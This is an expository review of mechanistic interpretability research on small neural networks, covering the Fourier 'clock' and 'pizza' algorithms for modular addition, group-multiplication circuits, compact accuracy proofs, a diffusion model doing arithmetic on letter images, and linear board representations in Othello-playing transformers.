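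Nanda and colleagues then fitted the complete formula to the network's logits. By adjusting only five coefficients, they explained 95% of the variance in about 1.44 million logits (113 for each of 12,769 pairs). When they replaced the logits with the formula's values, the test loss fell from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. The original loss already corresponded to a probability of about 99.99998% for the right answer.

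The improvement in loss is weaker evidence than the 95% figure and the fact that the discarded 5% did not help on the test pairs. The formula favors the right answer for every pair with any positive coefficients, so substituting it could improve almost any network's loss. A perfectly accurate description would have left the loss unchanged.

Ablations gave more direct evidence that the network depends on these waves. Removing any one key frequency from the logits raised the loss substantially, while removing any other frequency did not raise it at all. Removing everything except the key frequencies lowered the loss by 70%. When the researchers instead deleted the ten directions from the MLP activations, the loss rose to 5.27, worse than the 4.73 from giving all 113 answers equal probability. This suggests that the network had no backup method for addition.

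They also tested the middle of the computation. For 433 of the 512 MLP neurons, products of waves at a single frequency explained more than 85% of the variance in activation. Replacing all 433 with these expressions raised the loss by only 3%. However, Nanda wrote in a review of *A Mechanistic Interpretability Analysis of Grokking*, the blog post that preceded the paper, that people often overrate the results and that his group did not fully understand some details of even this small model.

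### Restricted and excluded loss

Knowing the mechanism let the researchers use two measures to look for it in versions of the network from before the test accuracy rose.

Restricted loss is the loss when the logits keep only a constant and the waves in a + b at the key frequencies, so it measures how well the network would do using only the formula. Excluded loss is the loss on the training pairs when only the key frequencies are removed. Memorized answers should be spread thinly over thousands of wave components, so deleting a few should hardly affect them. If excluded loss is high, the network must be getting its training answers from the formula.

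For the first 1,400 epochs, excluded loss fell along with training loss, as it should if the network was memorizing. Between epochs 1,400 and 9,400, training loss and test loss were both flat, but excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall. The network was gradually shifting from memorized answers to the formula on questions it already got right. The sudden drop in test loss came only between epochs 9,400 and 14,000, when weight decay removed what was left of the memorized answers.

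For thousands of epochs, then, the two measures contained information about the network's future answers that its test accuracy did not. This is the closest the 2023 work comes to a prediction that no one could have made from accuracy. But it was a prediction in hindsight, because the researchers took the key frequencies from the finished network. They suggest avoiding this by computing the excluded loss for each of the 56 frequencies and taking the largest. They also acknowledge that neither measure indicates when the test loss will drop.

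Kumar and Sankaranarayanan (2026), in *Flat Loss, Evolving Features*, avoided the hindsight in a simpler network with one hidden layer and modulus 31, trained with an unusual optimizer. At intervals during training, they fitted a separate output layer to the network's hidden activations, using only the training pairs, and never installed it in the network. They also chose the period to examine, updates 4,500 to 12,000, before starting the runs. In all 20 runs, the network's own accuracy on held-out pairs rose from zero to above 90% during this period, and the separate output layer reached 90% more than 3,000 updates earlier.

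That result predicts held-out answers before the network can produce them, without using held-out labels. However, it relies on the hidden activations being useful rather than on the Fourier formula. The share of the activations' variation that depended only on a + b rose from about 2% to 12% over the same period, so most of the variation still depended on something else.

### How new the held-out pairs were

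The formula covers all 8,939 pairs held out of training, but these don't qualify as untested inputs because the researchers had observed the network's behavior on every one. While working out the mechanism, they plotted the network's attention and neuron activations over all 12,769 pairs. *Grokking Modular Addition* (Balcells, 2024), a replication of the work, also starts by running every possible input through the network.

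Not all of the account depends on those runs. The waves in the number vectors and the ten directions in the output weights come from the weights alone. The pairs were necessary for the step in between, where attention and the MLP neurons multiply the waves. That is also the messiest step, and the one where an error on a few particular pairs would be easiest to miss. A fit that explains 95% of the variance is an average over all pairs and can't rule out such errors. (Later researchers proved guarantees about such networks mathematically, and others found networks that add by a rival method.)

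The researchers could easily have run a stricter test by fitting the five coefficients on the training pairs and then predicting the logits of the held-out pairs. The formula would very likely have passed, because five coefficients can't overfit that much data and the logits it predicts for a pair depend only on the sum of a and b. Each possible remainder is the answer to 113 pairs, about 34 of which were in the training set. If the formula is right, a held-out pair should produce nearly the same logits as the training pairs with the same answer.

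Test accuracy is close to 100%, so knowing the formula barely improves predictions of the network's answers. But the formula also predicts a ranking of the 112 wrong answers for each pair of inputs, which test accuracy doesn't measure.

The ranking can distinguish mechanisms that give the same answer to every input. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied networks without attention, in which each hidden neuron responds to the sum of the two inputs' vectors at one frequency. A single neuron's output contains the correct wave, cos(w(a+b−c)), plus several unwanted ones. With enough neurons at different positions in the cycle, most of the unwanted waves cancel. They proved that, in an idealized version of this network, the unwanted waves that remain give the logits extra peaks at 2a and 2b, each half as high as the peak at the right answer.

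For 3 + 6 modulo 7, both mechanisms answer 2, but their runners-up differ. The extra peaks in He and colleagues' network are at 6 and 5, while the two-frequency formula ranks 6 and 5 below 1 and 3. The network's runners-up depend on the two numbers separately, whereas the formula's depend only on the sum and so are the same for 3 + 6 and 4 + 5.

Their work also exposes a weakness in the held-out set. During the memorization stage, their network was right on any held-out pair (b, a) whose mirror image (a, b) was in the training set, and it failed on the rest. A network that treats its two inputs alike gives both pairs the same answer, so memorizing one is enough to get the other right. In a random split with 30% for training, about 30% of the held-out pairs have a mirror image in the training set, so some 2,700 of the 8,939 may be less new than they seem. The remaining pairs, more than 6,000,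 have no mirror image in the training set.

Researchers also can't test this network on inputs beyond the 12,769 pairs of numbers from 0 to 112, because it has no token for any other number, such as 113 or 3.5. An experimenter could compute where 3.5 would fall on each of the circles and write that vector into the network, but this would be an intervention on its activations, not a test on a new input. With language models, researchers can try longer numbers or different wording, and the Fourier features in those models have to keep working under such changes.

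### Other networks and other operations

The general form of the algorithm can still be tested on networks that nobody had examined when it was worked out. Nanda and colleagues trained four more copies of their network from different random starting weights. Each used three or four key frequencies, which differed from copy to copy. Removing them raised the loss to between 6.5 and 11, while removing everything else lowered it, as in the first network. Someone who knew the mechanism could have predicted this pattern for a new copy, but not which frequencies it would use. In their own networks, He and colleagues found that the starting weights determine the frequency each neuron ends up with. The frequency that comes to dominate a neuron during training tends to be the one that starts out larger and better aligned between the neuron's input and output weights.

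The formula fits some networks much worse than others. For networks with two layers instead of one, it explained between 84% and 92% of the variance in the logits. Three networks trained with dropout, which switches off random neurons during training, reached 99.6% accuracy, but the formula explained only 71% to 74% of the variance in their logits.

The formula fit worst for a one-layer network trained on 80% of the pairs, where it explained 63.9% of the variance. Nanda and colleagues found just two key frequencies in this network, 38 and 41. With equal coefficients of 1, those frequencies would give the right answer a lead of only 0.15 over the highest-scoring wrong answer, compared with 2.41 for the main network's five frequencies. The two-frequency network probably uses something in addition to the formula. Its test accuracy was still above 99.95%, so accuracy did not show that the account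 was less complete for this network than for the others.

Other researchers have found similar waves in different network designs. Gromov (2023), in *Grokking modular arithmetic*, independently wrote down exact weights that solve a large class of modular arithmetic tasks in a two-layer network, and showed that ordinary training finds similar weights. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) reports grokking and the trigonometric mechanism in an image-generating model that receives numbers as pictures.

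Changing the operation was a harder test. In *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers*, Furuta, Minegishi and colleagues (2024) trained one-layer transformers on other calculations modulo 97. Networks that learned subtraction had a few key frequencies in their number vectors, much like networks that learned addition, but their output weights were strongly asymmetric. Networks that learned multiplication used all the frequencies about equally, so a prediction of a few key frequencies would have been wrong. Furuta and colleagues concluded that multiplication needs a different representation.

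*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) traces that result to the choice of waves. For a prime modulus, multiplying nonzero numbers amounts to adding exponents. Modulo 7, for instance, every nonzero number is a power of 3, with 3 equal to 3¹, 6 to 3³ and 4 to 3⁴. To multiply 3 by 6, add the exponents 1 and 3 to get 3⁴, which is 4, the remainder when 18 is divided by 7. Power and colleagues had pointed out in 2022 that the two tasks are indistinguishable to a network, since it receives only arbitrary symbols. When *The Discrete-Log Clock* arranged the numbers by exponent before looking for waves, the dense spectrum became sparse and the neurons fell into clean groups by frequency. The networks were multiplying by adding exponents around a circle. The mechanism for addition had carried over to multiplication after all, but predicting how it would look inside the network required knowing the order in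 which the network arranges its numbers.

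## Rival algorithms and proofs for modular addition (2023 to 2026)

A network can get every modular addition problem right without using the Fourier formula that Nanda and colleagues found. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small transformers to add modulo 59 and found two different methods among those that answered all 3,481 pairs of numbers correctly. They named the known method the clock and the new one the pizza.

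### Adding with midpoints

Both methods place the numbers around circles. The clock method then adds the two angles, which requires multiplication. The pizza method instead takes the midpoint of the two points. On a 12-hour clock face, the midpoint of 2 and 4 lies between the center and 3, and doubling 3 gives the sum, 6. The midpoint of 8 and 10 lies between the center and 9, and doubling 9 gives 18, which is also 6 on a clock.

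Averaging two points requires no multiplication. A network can double the midpoint's angle using absolute values, because |cos t| − |sin t| roughly equals cos 2t. An MLP can easily compute absolute values because its neurons replace negative numbers with zero (ReLU), so the outputs of two neurons that receive x and −x add up to |x|.

At frequency k, with w_k = 2πk/59, the midpoint is

$$\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\left(\cos\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w_k(a+b)}{2}\right)$$

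The part in parentheses gives the direction, and the size of the factor in front is the distance from the center. After the direction doubles, the logit for candidate c is

$$\left|\cos\frac{w_k(a-b)}{2}\right|\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

The clock formula is the pizza formula without the first factor. The right answer's logit is therefore the same for every pair under the clock formula but depends on a − b under the pizza formula.

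### Which pairs should have weak margins

The first factor is zero when a and b are exactly opposite each other on the circle. On a clock face, the pairs 1 and 7 and 2 and 8 both have their midpoint at the center, although their sums are 8 and 10. With an odd modulus, no two numbers are exactly opposite. For modulus 59, the pairs closest to opposite are those for which k(a − b) leaves a remainder of 29 or 30. Their factor is sin(π/118), or about 0.027, so the right answer's lead is about 1/38 as large as when a = b.

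Zhong and colleagues analyzed a pizza network whose three main circles had frequencies 17, 3 and 44. Solving for the difference gives the weakest pairs on each circle: those that differ by 26 or 33 at frequency 17, by 10 or 49 at frequency 3, and by 2 or 57 at frequency 44. If the circles have equal coefficients, the right answer's logit should vary like this:

| Difference between a and b | Frequency 17 | Frequency 3 | Frequency 44 | Sum |
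|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| 2 | 0.24 | 0.95 | 0.03 | 1.21 |
| 10 | 0.93 | 0.03 | 0.13 | 1.09 |
| 26 | 0.03 | 0.53 | 0.34 | 0.90 |

In the trained pizza network, the correct answer's logit was roughly the same for all input pairs with the same difference, a − b, and varied strongly between differences. A clock network showed no such pattern. With each network's number vectors reduced to a single circle, the pizza network's accuracy fell to 32.8% overall and to zero at particular values of a − b, while the clock network's accuracy did not depend on a − b. On the isolated circles, the pizza formula explained more than 99% of the variance in the pizza network's logits.

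The weak pairs were therefore the ones the formula predicts, but they appeared only after an intervention, since the intact network made no errors. The formula identifies the pairs for which a small disturbance can cause an error. It doesn't imply errors without a disturbance, even for a single circle, because its first factor never quite reaches zero. Zhong and colleagues had seen the dependence on a − b before they proposed the method, so the single-circle experiment is the better test.

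The clock formula explained about 75% of the variance on the same isolated circles in a network that doesn't use the clock method. Nanda and colleagues' formula had fit their networks with dropout no better, so its fit is weak evidence that those networks use the clock method.

The pizza network also had three extra circles, each at twice the frequency of a main one. At the doubled frequency the midpoint already points in the direction of a + b, and subtracting it adds this to the logit:

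$$-\cos(w_k(a-b))\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

For opposite pairs the first cosine is −1, so the extra circle helps most where the main circle is weakest. The paper reports accuracy with only three circles as both 91.4% and 99.7%, and accuracy with all six as 100%. In *Modular addition without black-boxes*, Yip, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) used the doubled frequencies to explain why pizza networks' logits resemble the clock's more than the pizza formula implies. A prediction based only on the main circles would have underestimated the margins for opposite pairs.

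A network's design influences which method it learns. When Zhong and colleagues mixed learned attention with constant attention, networks with mostly constant attention tended to learn the pizza method, while those with mostly learned attention tended to learn the clock method. But one wide transformer with ordinary attention learned the pizza method. Only 34% of their one-layer transformers arranged the numbers in circles. Others used lines or more complicated curves, and the researchers left those methods for later study.

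Finding waves inside a network is therefore not enough to identify its algorithm. Li (*Mechanistic Interpretability of Binary and Ternary Transformers*, 2024) found waves in transformers whose internal weights could only be +1 or −1, but could not determine which algorithm those transformers used.

### Three accounts of how networks combine shuffles

The numbers used in modular addition form a group, which is a set with a rule that combines any two elements into another element of the set. The rule must be associative, meaning that (ab)c = a(bc). One element must leave every other unchanged, and each element must have an inverse that undoes it. On a clock, adding 0 changes nothing and adding 9 undoes adding 3. The 120 ways of shuffling five cards also form a group, in which combining two shuffles means doing one after the other. Unlike in addition, changing the order can change the result.

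Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, trained networks with one hidden layer to combine two such shuffles. They explained the networks by representations. A representation ρ assigns a matrix to each element so that multiplying the matrices corresponds to combining the elements. In their account, the network multiplies the matrices for a and b and scores each candidate c by

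$$\mathrm{tr}\big(\rho(a)\,\rho(b)\,\rho(c)^{-1}\big)$$

where tr, the trace, adds up the diagonal entries. The trace is largest for the right answer, because the product is then the identity matrix. For modular addition, ρ(a) is a rotation by the angle w_k a and the trace is 2cos(w_k(a+b−c)), so the clock formula is a special case. Traces from just two representations explained 84.8% of the variance in the logits of the shuffling network. Replacing the logits with this approximation lowered the test loss by 70%.

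Stander, Yu and colleagues studied the same design on the same task in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* (2023). They found no evidence of matrix multiplication, except for a one-dimensional representation, where it reduces to multiplying +1 and −1. They concluded that most neurons check something simpler, such as whether the two shuffles together move a card from place 1 to place 5. The set of all shuffles that do this is a coset.

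Suppose the first shuffle moves a card from place 1 to place m, and the second moves whatever is in place n to place 5. The card ends up in place 5 only if m = n. The network can assign the values −4, −2, 0, 2 and 4 to the five possible places m, and the same values with opposite signs to the places n, so that the two values add up to zero exactly when m = n. An active neuron is therefore evidence that the card is not in place 5. Twenty-five such facts, one for each pair of starting and final places, are enough to identify any shuffle of five cards.

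ReLU makes each neuron less informative, because the neuron outputs zero when the sum is negative as well as when it is zero. If the coset account is right, replacing ReLU with an absolute value should help. Stander and colleagues made that change in 128 trained networks, and the average loss fell from about 2 × 10⁻⁶ to 4 × 10⁻¹³. This improvement does not follow from the representation account. Stander and colleagues also showed that the number of cosets shared by the right answer and a candidate answer correlates with the trace, so the coset account can explain the logits that Chughtai and colleagues found.

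Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, argued that both groups had described individual neurons correctly but not how the neurons work together. Wu and colleagues found that the representation's matrices permute a small set of vectors learned by the network. One four-dimensional representation needs five such vectors, and a complete circuit needs 25 neurons, one for each ordered pair of vectors. Another four-dimensional representation needs at least ten vectors and 100 neurons. This explains a puzzling result from Chughtai and colleagues, whose networks learned the first representation much more often.

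Wu and colleagues also repeated the interventions of Stander and colleagues on a network that the coset account cannot describe, and got results in the same direction. Passing these tests is therefore weaker evidence for the coset account than failing them would have been against it. Correctly forecasting outputs is even weaker evidence, because all three accounts imply the right answer for each of the 14,400 pairs of shuffles. A correct forecast, even on a new pair, cannot show which account is right.

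### From a mechanism to a guarantee

A more demanding test is to use the mechanism to prove something about every input. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) did this for 151 small transformers that find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Each transformer has a single attention head, which attends much more to larger numbers and copies what it attends to. Increasing a number by 1 multiplies the attention it receives by about 3.4.

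The researchers write a program that takes a network's weights and returns a percentage, and they prove that this percentage never exceeds the network's true accuracy. If the account of the mechanism is wrong, the percentage may be too low to be useful, but it is still a valid lower bound.

Running a network on all 16.8 million inputs takes about 10¹⁴ arithmetic operations and gives its exact accuracy, which averaged 99.92%. By checking the attention and copying steps separately, the researchers proved an accuracy of at least 95.3% with about 34 million operations. A proof that relied on more of the mechanism took about 2 million operations but guaranteed only 70.2%.

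The guarantees drop because the researchers have to assume the worst about everything their account leaves out. In the input 62, 62, 63, 62, for example, the 63 receives about 53% of the attention and the three 62s share the rest. Full attention to a number raises its logit by about 21.7 relative to the others, so 63 leads 62 by only about 1.5. The network also has a direct route from the last number to the output, which the account treats as unimportant. The entries in this route are about 2.5 in size. Researchers who know only that size must allow for the route raising the logit of 62 by 2.5 and lowering that of 63 by 2.5. This would put 62 ahead, so they can't count the input as correct, even if the network gets it right.

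Such errors compound across several components because the researchers must also assume they combine in the worst possible way. One crude treatment of the leftover parts lowered the guaranteed accuracy to 0.0003% for the same networks, whose actual accuracy was 99.92%.

Wu and colleagues applied the method to the shuffling networks. In an idealized network that follows their account, the right answer has the same margin for every pair of shuffles, so checking one pair is enough. They bounded how far the real network's logits could be from the ideal ones. This guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 of 100 networks, in about a third of the time it took to run every input. For roughly half of the networks, the guaranteed accuracy was 0%.

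Many of the networks with no guarantee did not fit the account, for example because some pairs of vectors had no neuron. Wu and colleagues therefore say that they understand only about half of the networks, although the other half showed no difference in accuracy. The coset account produced a guarantee of 0% for every network, but this doesn't refute it, because the researchers may have made assumptions that were too pessimistic when they turned it into a proof.

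For the pizza method, Yip and colleagues examined how the MLP doubles the midpoint's direction, a step that Zhong and colleagues had checked by running every input. Each neuron responds most strongly to midpoints in a particular direction and contributes to the output at twice the corresponding angle. Added together, the neurons approximate an integral:

$$\int_{-\pi}^{\pi}\mathrm{ReLU}\!\left[\cos\!\left(\tfrac{w_k(a+b)}{2}+\phi\right)\right]\cos(w_kc+2\phi)\,d\phi=\tfrac{2}{3}\cos(w_k(a+b-c))$$

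Each neuron supplies one rectangle under the curve, and the neurons' angles are spread roughly evenly around the circle. The approximation error depends on the widths of the rectangles and the steepness of the curve, so the researchers could bound it from the weights without running the network on all 3,481 pairs. They proved that the relative error is below 1 for the nonlinear part of the MLP's output, so the integral describes this part better than assuming it is always zero. This bound is much weaker than a guarantee that the whole network answers correctly.

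### One abstract algorithm for clock and pizza

McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, proposed that the clock and pizza methods are versions of the same algorithm. They modeled this algorithm on the Chinese remainder theorem, which recovers a number from its remainders. For example, if a number below 91 leaves 3 after division by 7 and 10 after division by 13, it must be 10. Each remainder narrows the answer to a coset, the set of numbers that leave that remainder, and the two cosets have only one number below 91 in common.

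A prime modulus has no such factors, but a neuron tuned to one frequency is active for a group of numbers that are close together on that frequency's circle, which the researchers call an approximate coset. Each frequency narrows down the answer in a different way, and only the right answer is consistent with all of them.

This account predicts how many frequencies a network needs. For modulus n, suppose the logits are sums of m equally weighted cosines with random frequencies. McCracken and colleagues proved that the right answer leads every other by more than δm, with probability at least ρ, if

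$$m>\frac{2\ln n-2\ln(2-2\rho)}{\ln(\pi/\delta)-1}$$

With δ = 0.1 and ρ = 0.9, six frequencies are enough for modulus 113, and 13 are enough for modulus 1,000,000. In clock networks, pizza networks and networks made only of MLPs, the number of frequencies did grow roughly with the logarithm of the modulus. But one-hidden-layer MLPs without a trainable table of number vectors used about n/2 frequencies, and the researchers did not know why.

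The shared description helps predict the internal structure of a newly trained network, but it omits the factor that depends on a − b, so it can't be used to predict which pairs a damaged pizza network will get wrong. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) connects the two methods through geometry and reports that networks trained on modular addition tend to develop a common arrangement of logits. McCracken and colleagues conjecture that approximate cosets will also explain networks trained on other groups, but they tested only modular addition.

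### Adding pictures of letters

Each number has its own token in all of these networks except the image generator mentioned earlier. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* describes that generator, a diffusion model, which turns random noise into an image over many steps. The letters A to W stood for the numbers 0 to 22, and the model was given two letters and had to draw the letter for their sum. When the researchers held out a pair from training, they also held out the same pair in reverse order.

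When each letter always had the same picture, a one-layer model learned to add held-out pairs almost perfectly. With 256 handwritten versions of each letter, the same design failed to generalize, even after the researchers made it wider, because its attention heads received vectors in which different letters were mixed together. Adding an MLP before the attention layer separated the letters and raised accuracy on held-out pairs to about 94%. A standard two-layer model did even better. Unlike a table of number vectors, a collection of handwritten letters doesn't automatically give each input the definite place on the circle that the trigonometric method needs.

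The researchers also tested when the model does the arithmetic. At different points in a 50-step run, they replaced the unfinished answer with a noisy picture of a wrong letter. The model corrected some early replacements, but none from step 20 onward. Around the same time, its internal waves spread over many more frequencies. The step with the greatest acceleration in this spread predicted when correction would fail, with an R² of 0.84 across several moduli and two character sets.

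That prediction failed when the researchers changed what the model learned to output at each step. On a simpler version of the task, with points on a circle instead of letters, a model trained to predict the noise lost the ability to correct errors at step 34, but the internal signal indicated that this happened at step 3.

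## Board states inside an Othello-playing model (2022 to 2023)

The board game Othello has far too many possible games for researchers to run a model on all of them, as they can with a network that adds modulo 113, which has only 12,769 possible inputs. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a transformer on lists of Othello moves and looked inside it for a representation of the board, which never appears in its input. They found what the model represents midway through its computation and how that affects its choice of move, which is only part of a mechanism. They tested this part on boards that no legal game can produce.

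### The game and the model

In Othello, two players, Black and White, take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. The game starts with four discs in the center, black on D4 and E5 and white on D5 and E4, and Black moves first. A player must place a disc on an empty square so that it traps one or more of the opponent's discs in a straight line between it and another of the player's discs. The trapped discs then change color. If Black opens on C5, the white disc on D5 lies between C5 and E5 and turns black. A player with no legal move passes. A disc can change color many times in a game, so working out the current board from a list of moves takes some calculation.

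The model has eight layers and a vocabulary of 60 tokens, one for each square where a player can place a disc. The input doesn't indicate that C4 is next to C5, or that there is a board at all. Li and colleagues trained the model to predict the next move in 20 million games of random legal play. Knowing which moves were legal helped to predict these games, but knowing strategy didn't.

On held-out games, the model's top prediction was an illegal move in 0.01% of cases, compared with 93.29% before training. This measure is lenient because the model needs to produce only one legal move in each position. *From States to Dynamics* (Cao, Hindupur and Ba, 2026) instead measured the total probability on illegal moves, which rose to 7.1% by move 58.

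### Removing a quarter of the game tree

To check whether the model had memorized its training games, Li and colleagues trained a new copy on 20 million games, none of which opened with C5, one of Black's four possible first moves. Its top prediction was illegal in 0.02% of cases. If a quarter of the test games opened with C5 and every error came from those games, their error rate would still be only 0.08%.

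A model that looked up the moves so far in a table of training games would find no entry for a game that opened with C5. The result rules out that kind of memorization. But it doesn't show that the model can handle new boards, because different move orders can lead to the same board. The moves C5, C6, D6 produce this position, and so do D6, C6, C5:

| | C | D | E | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **3** | | | | |
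| **4** | | black | white | |
| **5** | black | black | black | |
| **6** | white | black | | |

White moves next in both cases and can play only C4 or E6. The second order opens with D6, so the training games could include this board even without any C5 openings. Li and colleagues acknowledge the overlap and explain that they wanted to keep the model from memorizing the input, which consists only of moves.

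But the overlap alone can't explain the model's success. To benefit from having seen the board after D6, C6, C5, the model has to treat C5, C6, D6 the same way. Tracking the board would do this, although a cruder summary of the moves might sometimes work too.

### Reading the board as "mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty from the model's activations. Always guessing "empty" would be wrong about 47% of the time. Linear probes, which can only take weighted sums of the activations, were wrong at least 20.4% of the time, not much better than the 26.7% error rate of linear probes on an untrained network. Nonlinear probes, which have a hidden layer, were wrong as little as 1.7% of the time.

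Li and colleagues concluded that the trained model represents the board, but not in a simple linear form. On the untrained network, whose activations preserve some information about the moves, a nonlinear probe was wrong about 26% of the time. If the probe were working out the board itself from a simple record of the moves, it should have done well there too.

Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found that the problem was the choice of labels. The model predicts moves for both players under the same rules, so legal moves depend on whether each disc belongs to the player about to move ("mine") or to the opponent ("yours"). Linear probes trained with these labels reached up to 99.6% accuracy on held-out games, compared with 75.0% for probes trained with black and white labels. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023),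 in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, independently got 99.5% with "mine" and "yours" and about 75% with black and white on a model they had trained.

A short calculation explains why the labels matter so much. For an occupied square, let m be 1 if the disc is "mine" and −1 if it is "yours", and let t be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black exactly when m and t are equal. A linear probe that reads these two quantities computes

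$$um + vt + b$$

and should give a positive result for black discs and a negative one for white. The two cases with a black disc require u + v + b > 0 and −u − v + b > 0, which add up to b > 0. The two cases with a white disc require u − v + b < 0 and −u + v + b < 0, which add up to b < 0. No choice of u, v and b can satisfy both.

Such a probe can still tell occupied squares from empty ones. If it gets all the empty squares right and guesses the color of the rest, it will be right about 53% + 47%/2, or 76.5%, of the time. Linear probes for black and white achieved close to this accuracy.

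Researchers had a similar difficulty with the networks that multiply by adding exponents, where they could see the waves only after putting the numbers in the right order. A search for a simple structure may fail just because the researchers described the inputs differently from how the network represents them.

Nanda has written that he leaned toward a linear form beforehand but thought either result was plausible. He expected networks to represent features as directions in activation space, and guessed that the nonlinear probe was building the board out of simpler linear features. But Li and colleagues had controlled the model's moves through their nonlinear probe, which he took as moderate evidence against his view. The idea of "mine" and "yours" came later, from a neuron that responded to a particular pair of colors on one player's turn and to the reverse pair on the other's.

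Nanda also reports hearing afterwards that the interpretability researcher Chris Olah had registered a prediction in advance that the representation would be linear, while Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both papers, had expected a nonlinear one. Olah was right, but his prediction concerned the form of the activations, not the model's behavior on any input.

### Editing one square

A model may represent the board without using that representation to choose moves. In a one-layer model, Hazineh and colleagues could read the board from the activations with a linear probe, but when they edited the encoded board, the model's moves did not change to match.

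Li and colleagues changed one square of the eight-layer model's internal board to test whether the model uses that board to choose moves. Suppose they change E4 from white to black in the position above. White could then also play F3, because the black discs on E4 and D5 would lie between F3 and the white disc on C6. The model should now favor F3 along with C4 and E6 if it chooses moves from its internal board, but still just C4 and E6 if it relies only on the sequence of moves.

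No legal game produces this edited board, because the discs on C5, C6 and D6 can only have been placed in the two orders given earlier, and E4 is white after both.

The researchers begin the edit after the fourth layer, at the position of the latest move. They take the activation vector x there, compute the loss L between the probe's reading of x and the desired board B′, and change x in small steps to reduce that loss:

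$$x' \leftarrow x - \alpha\,\frac{\partial L(p(x),B')}{\partial x}$$

Here p is the probe and α sets the size of the step. The researchers then run the next layer, whose attention heads still bring in information from unedited earlier positions. This can undo part of the change. In one example, the layer after the first edit restored the disc's original color. The researchers therefore repeat the edit after every remaining layer. Starting too early disturbs layers that haven't yet built an accurate board, and starting too late leaves too little computation for the model to work out the new moves.

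Li and colleagues tested 1,000 edits that led to reachable boards and 1,000 that led to unreachable ones. To score an edit, they counted the legal moves on the edited board, N, and took the model's N highest-scoring moves. The score is the number of illegal moves among these plus the number of legal moves missing from them. The baseline is the same count for the unedited model. Nanda and colleagues later ran similar experiments with a simpler method.

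| Edit | Method | Average errors without editing | Average errors with editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change a square, reachable board | Nonlinear probe | 2.68 | 0.12 |
| Change a square, unreachable board | Nonlinear probe | 2.59 | 0.06 |
| Flip a disc | Vector addition | 2.72 | 0.10 |
| Erase a disc | Vector addition | 2.73 | 0.02 |

Every illegal move in the top N takes the place of a legal one, so errors on this measure come in pairs. An average of 0.12 therefore means the model's top N moves were exactly the legal moves on the edited board in at least 94% of cases, and the same calculation gives at least 97% for the unreachable boards.

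Li and colleagues had trained the probe only to report the board, so it had no direct information about which moves were legal. Still, an optimization procedure that can change hundreds of numbers at every layer might push the model into a strange state that happens to give the right result. The simpler method makes this less of a worry. To turn a disc into one of "mine", Nanda and colleagues added the probe's "mine" direction for that square to the residual stream at each layer:

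$$x' \leftarrow x + \alpha\, d_{\text{square},\,\text{mine}}$$

The direction comes directly from the linear probe, so only the strength α needs adjusting. This method worked about as well as the original for flipping discs and better for erasing them.

Baldwin (2024), in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT's Emergent Representations*, trained a similar model and edited its internal board to change the disc on A1 from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves. The directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit also turned B2 black inside the model. The model then wrongly gave a low probability to B4, which was legal on the board Baldwin intended but illegal on the board the model now represented.

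Baldwin also replaced the model's entire activation vector at the current position with one built from the board of a different game. In about 28,000 tests, replacements after the fourth or fifth layer worked best. The model clearly separated legal from illegal moves on the new board, though less cleanly than after an edit to one square.

*MetaOthello* (Chawla, Hall and Lovato, 2026) found the same kind of representation in models trained on variants of Othello that change what happens to captured discs. In one variant only the outermost two change color, and in another the captured discs disappear. Linear probes for "mine" and "yours" worked for each variant. When a model had learned two games, the researchers could edit boards in one using a probe trained on the other nearly as well as with the matching probe.

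Lee, Viégas and Wattenberg (2026), in *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions*, found that the 192 directions for 64 squares and three states have a common structure. They scored each combination of square s and state c as

$$r_s^\top B f_c$$

where r_s is a vector for the square, f_c is a vector for the state, and B is a matrix computed from the model's activations. This reads the board with about 99% accuracy using 42% fewer parameters than separate linear probes. Edits based on it produced almost no errors on 1,000 held-out samples, even when they changed several squares at once. However, Lee and colleagues tried a range of edit strengths for every sample, which makes a low error count easier to reach than with one fixed strength.

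### Edited boards and new games

The unreachable boards are a severe test of how the model uses its board representation. A model that had memorized which moves go with which sequences or boards would have nothing stored for them. The rules of Othello also determine which moves are legal on each edited board, and the unedited model averages 2.59 errors when scored against those moves.

Grant and colleagues' warning about interventions applies here, since editing an activation might trigger a normally inactive part of the network. But a false confirmation seems much less likely than in their example, because that part would have to find the legal moves on an unfamiliar board rather than just push a single score above zero.

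But unreachable boards are internal states and not new inputs, so these experiments don't establish that the model will represent the right board in an untested game. How the model works out the board is also only partly understood. Nanda and colleagues traced how it identifies empty squares. Attention heads in the first layer copy information about which squares the players have used, and a probe can then tell empty from occupied squares with 98.9% accuracy. The researchers also found that the model represents which discs the latest move flipped, but they did not work out how it computes the flips.

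For an ordinary new game, the account predicts a legal move, but the 0.01% error rate is enough to predict that. The account could yield a different prediction in a game where the probe shows a wrong board. The model should then favor moves that are legal on the wrong board, even if they are illegal on the real one, as it did after Baldwin's edit to A1. This prediction would be less reliable late in the game, when the model sometimes computes the legal moves before it has computed the whole board.

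*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024) describes testing Othello-playing models on new games, made by replacing some moves with other legal moves. The model trained on random games continued these almost perfectly. This was more a test of held-out inputs than of a distribution shift, because the model's training games already consisted of random legal moves.

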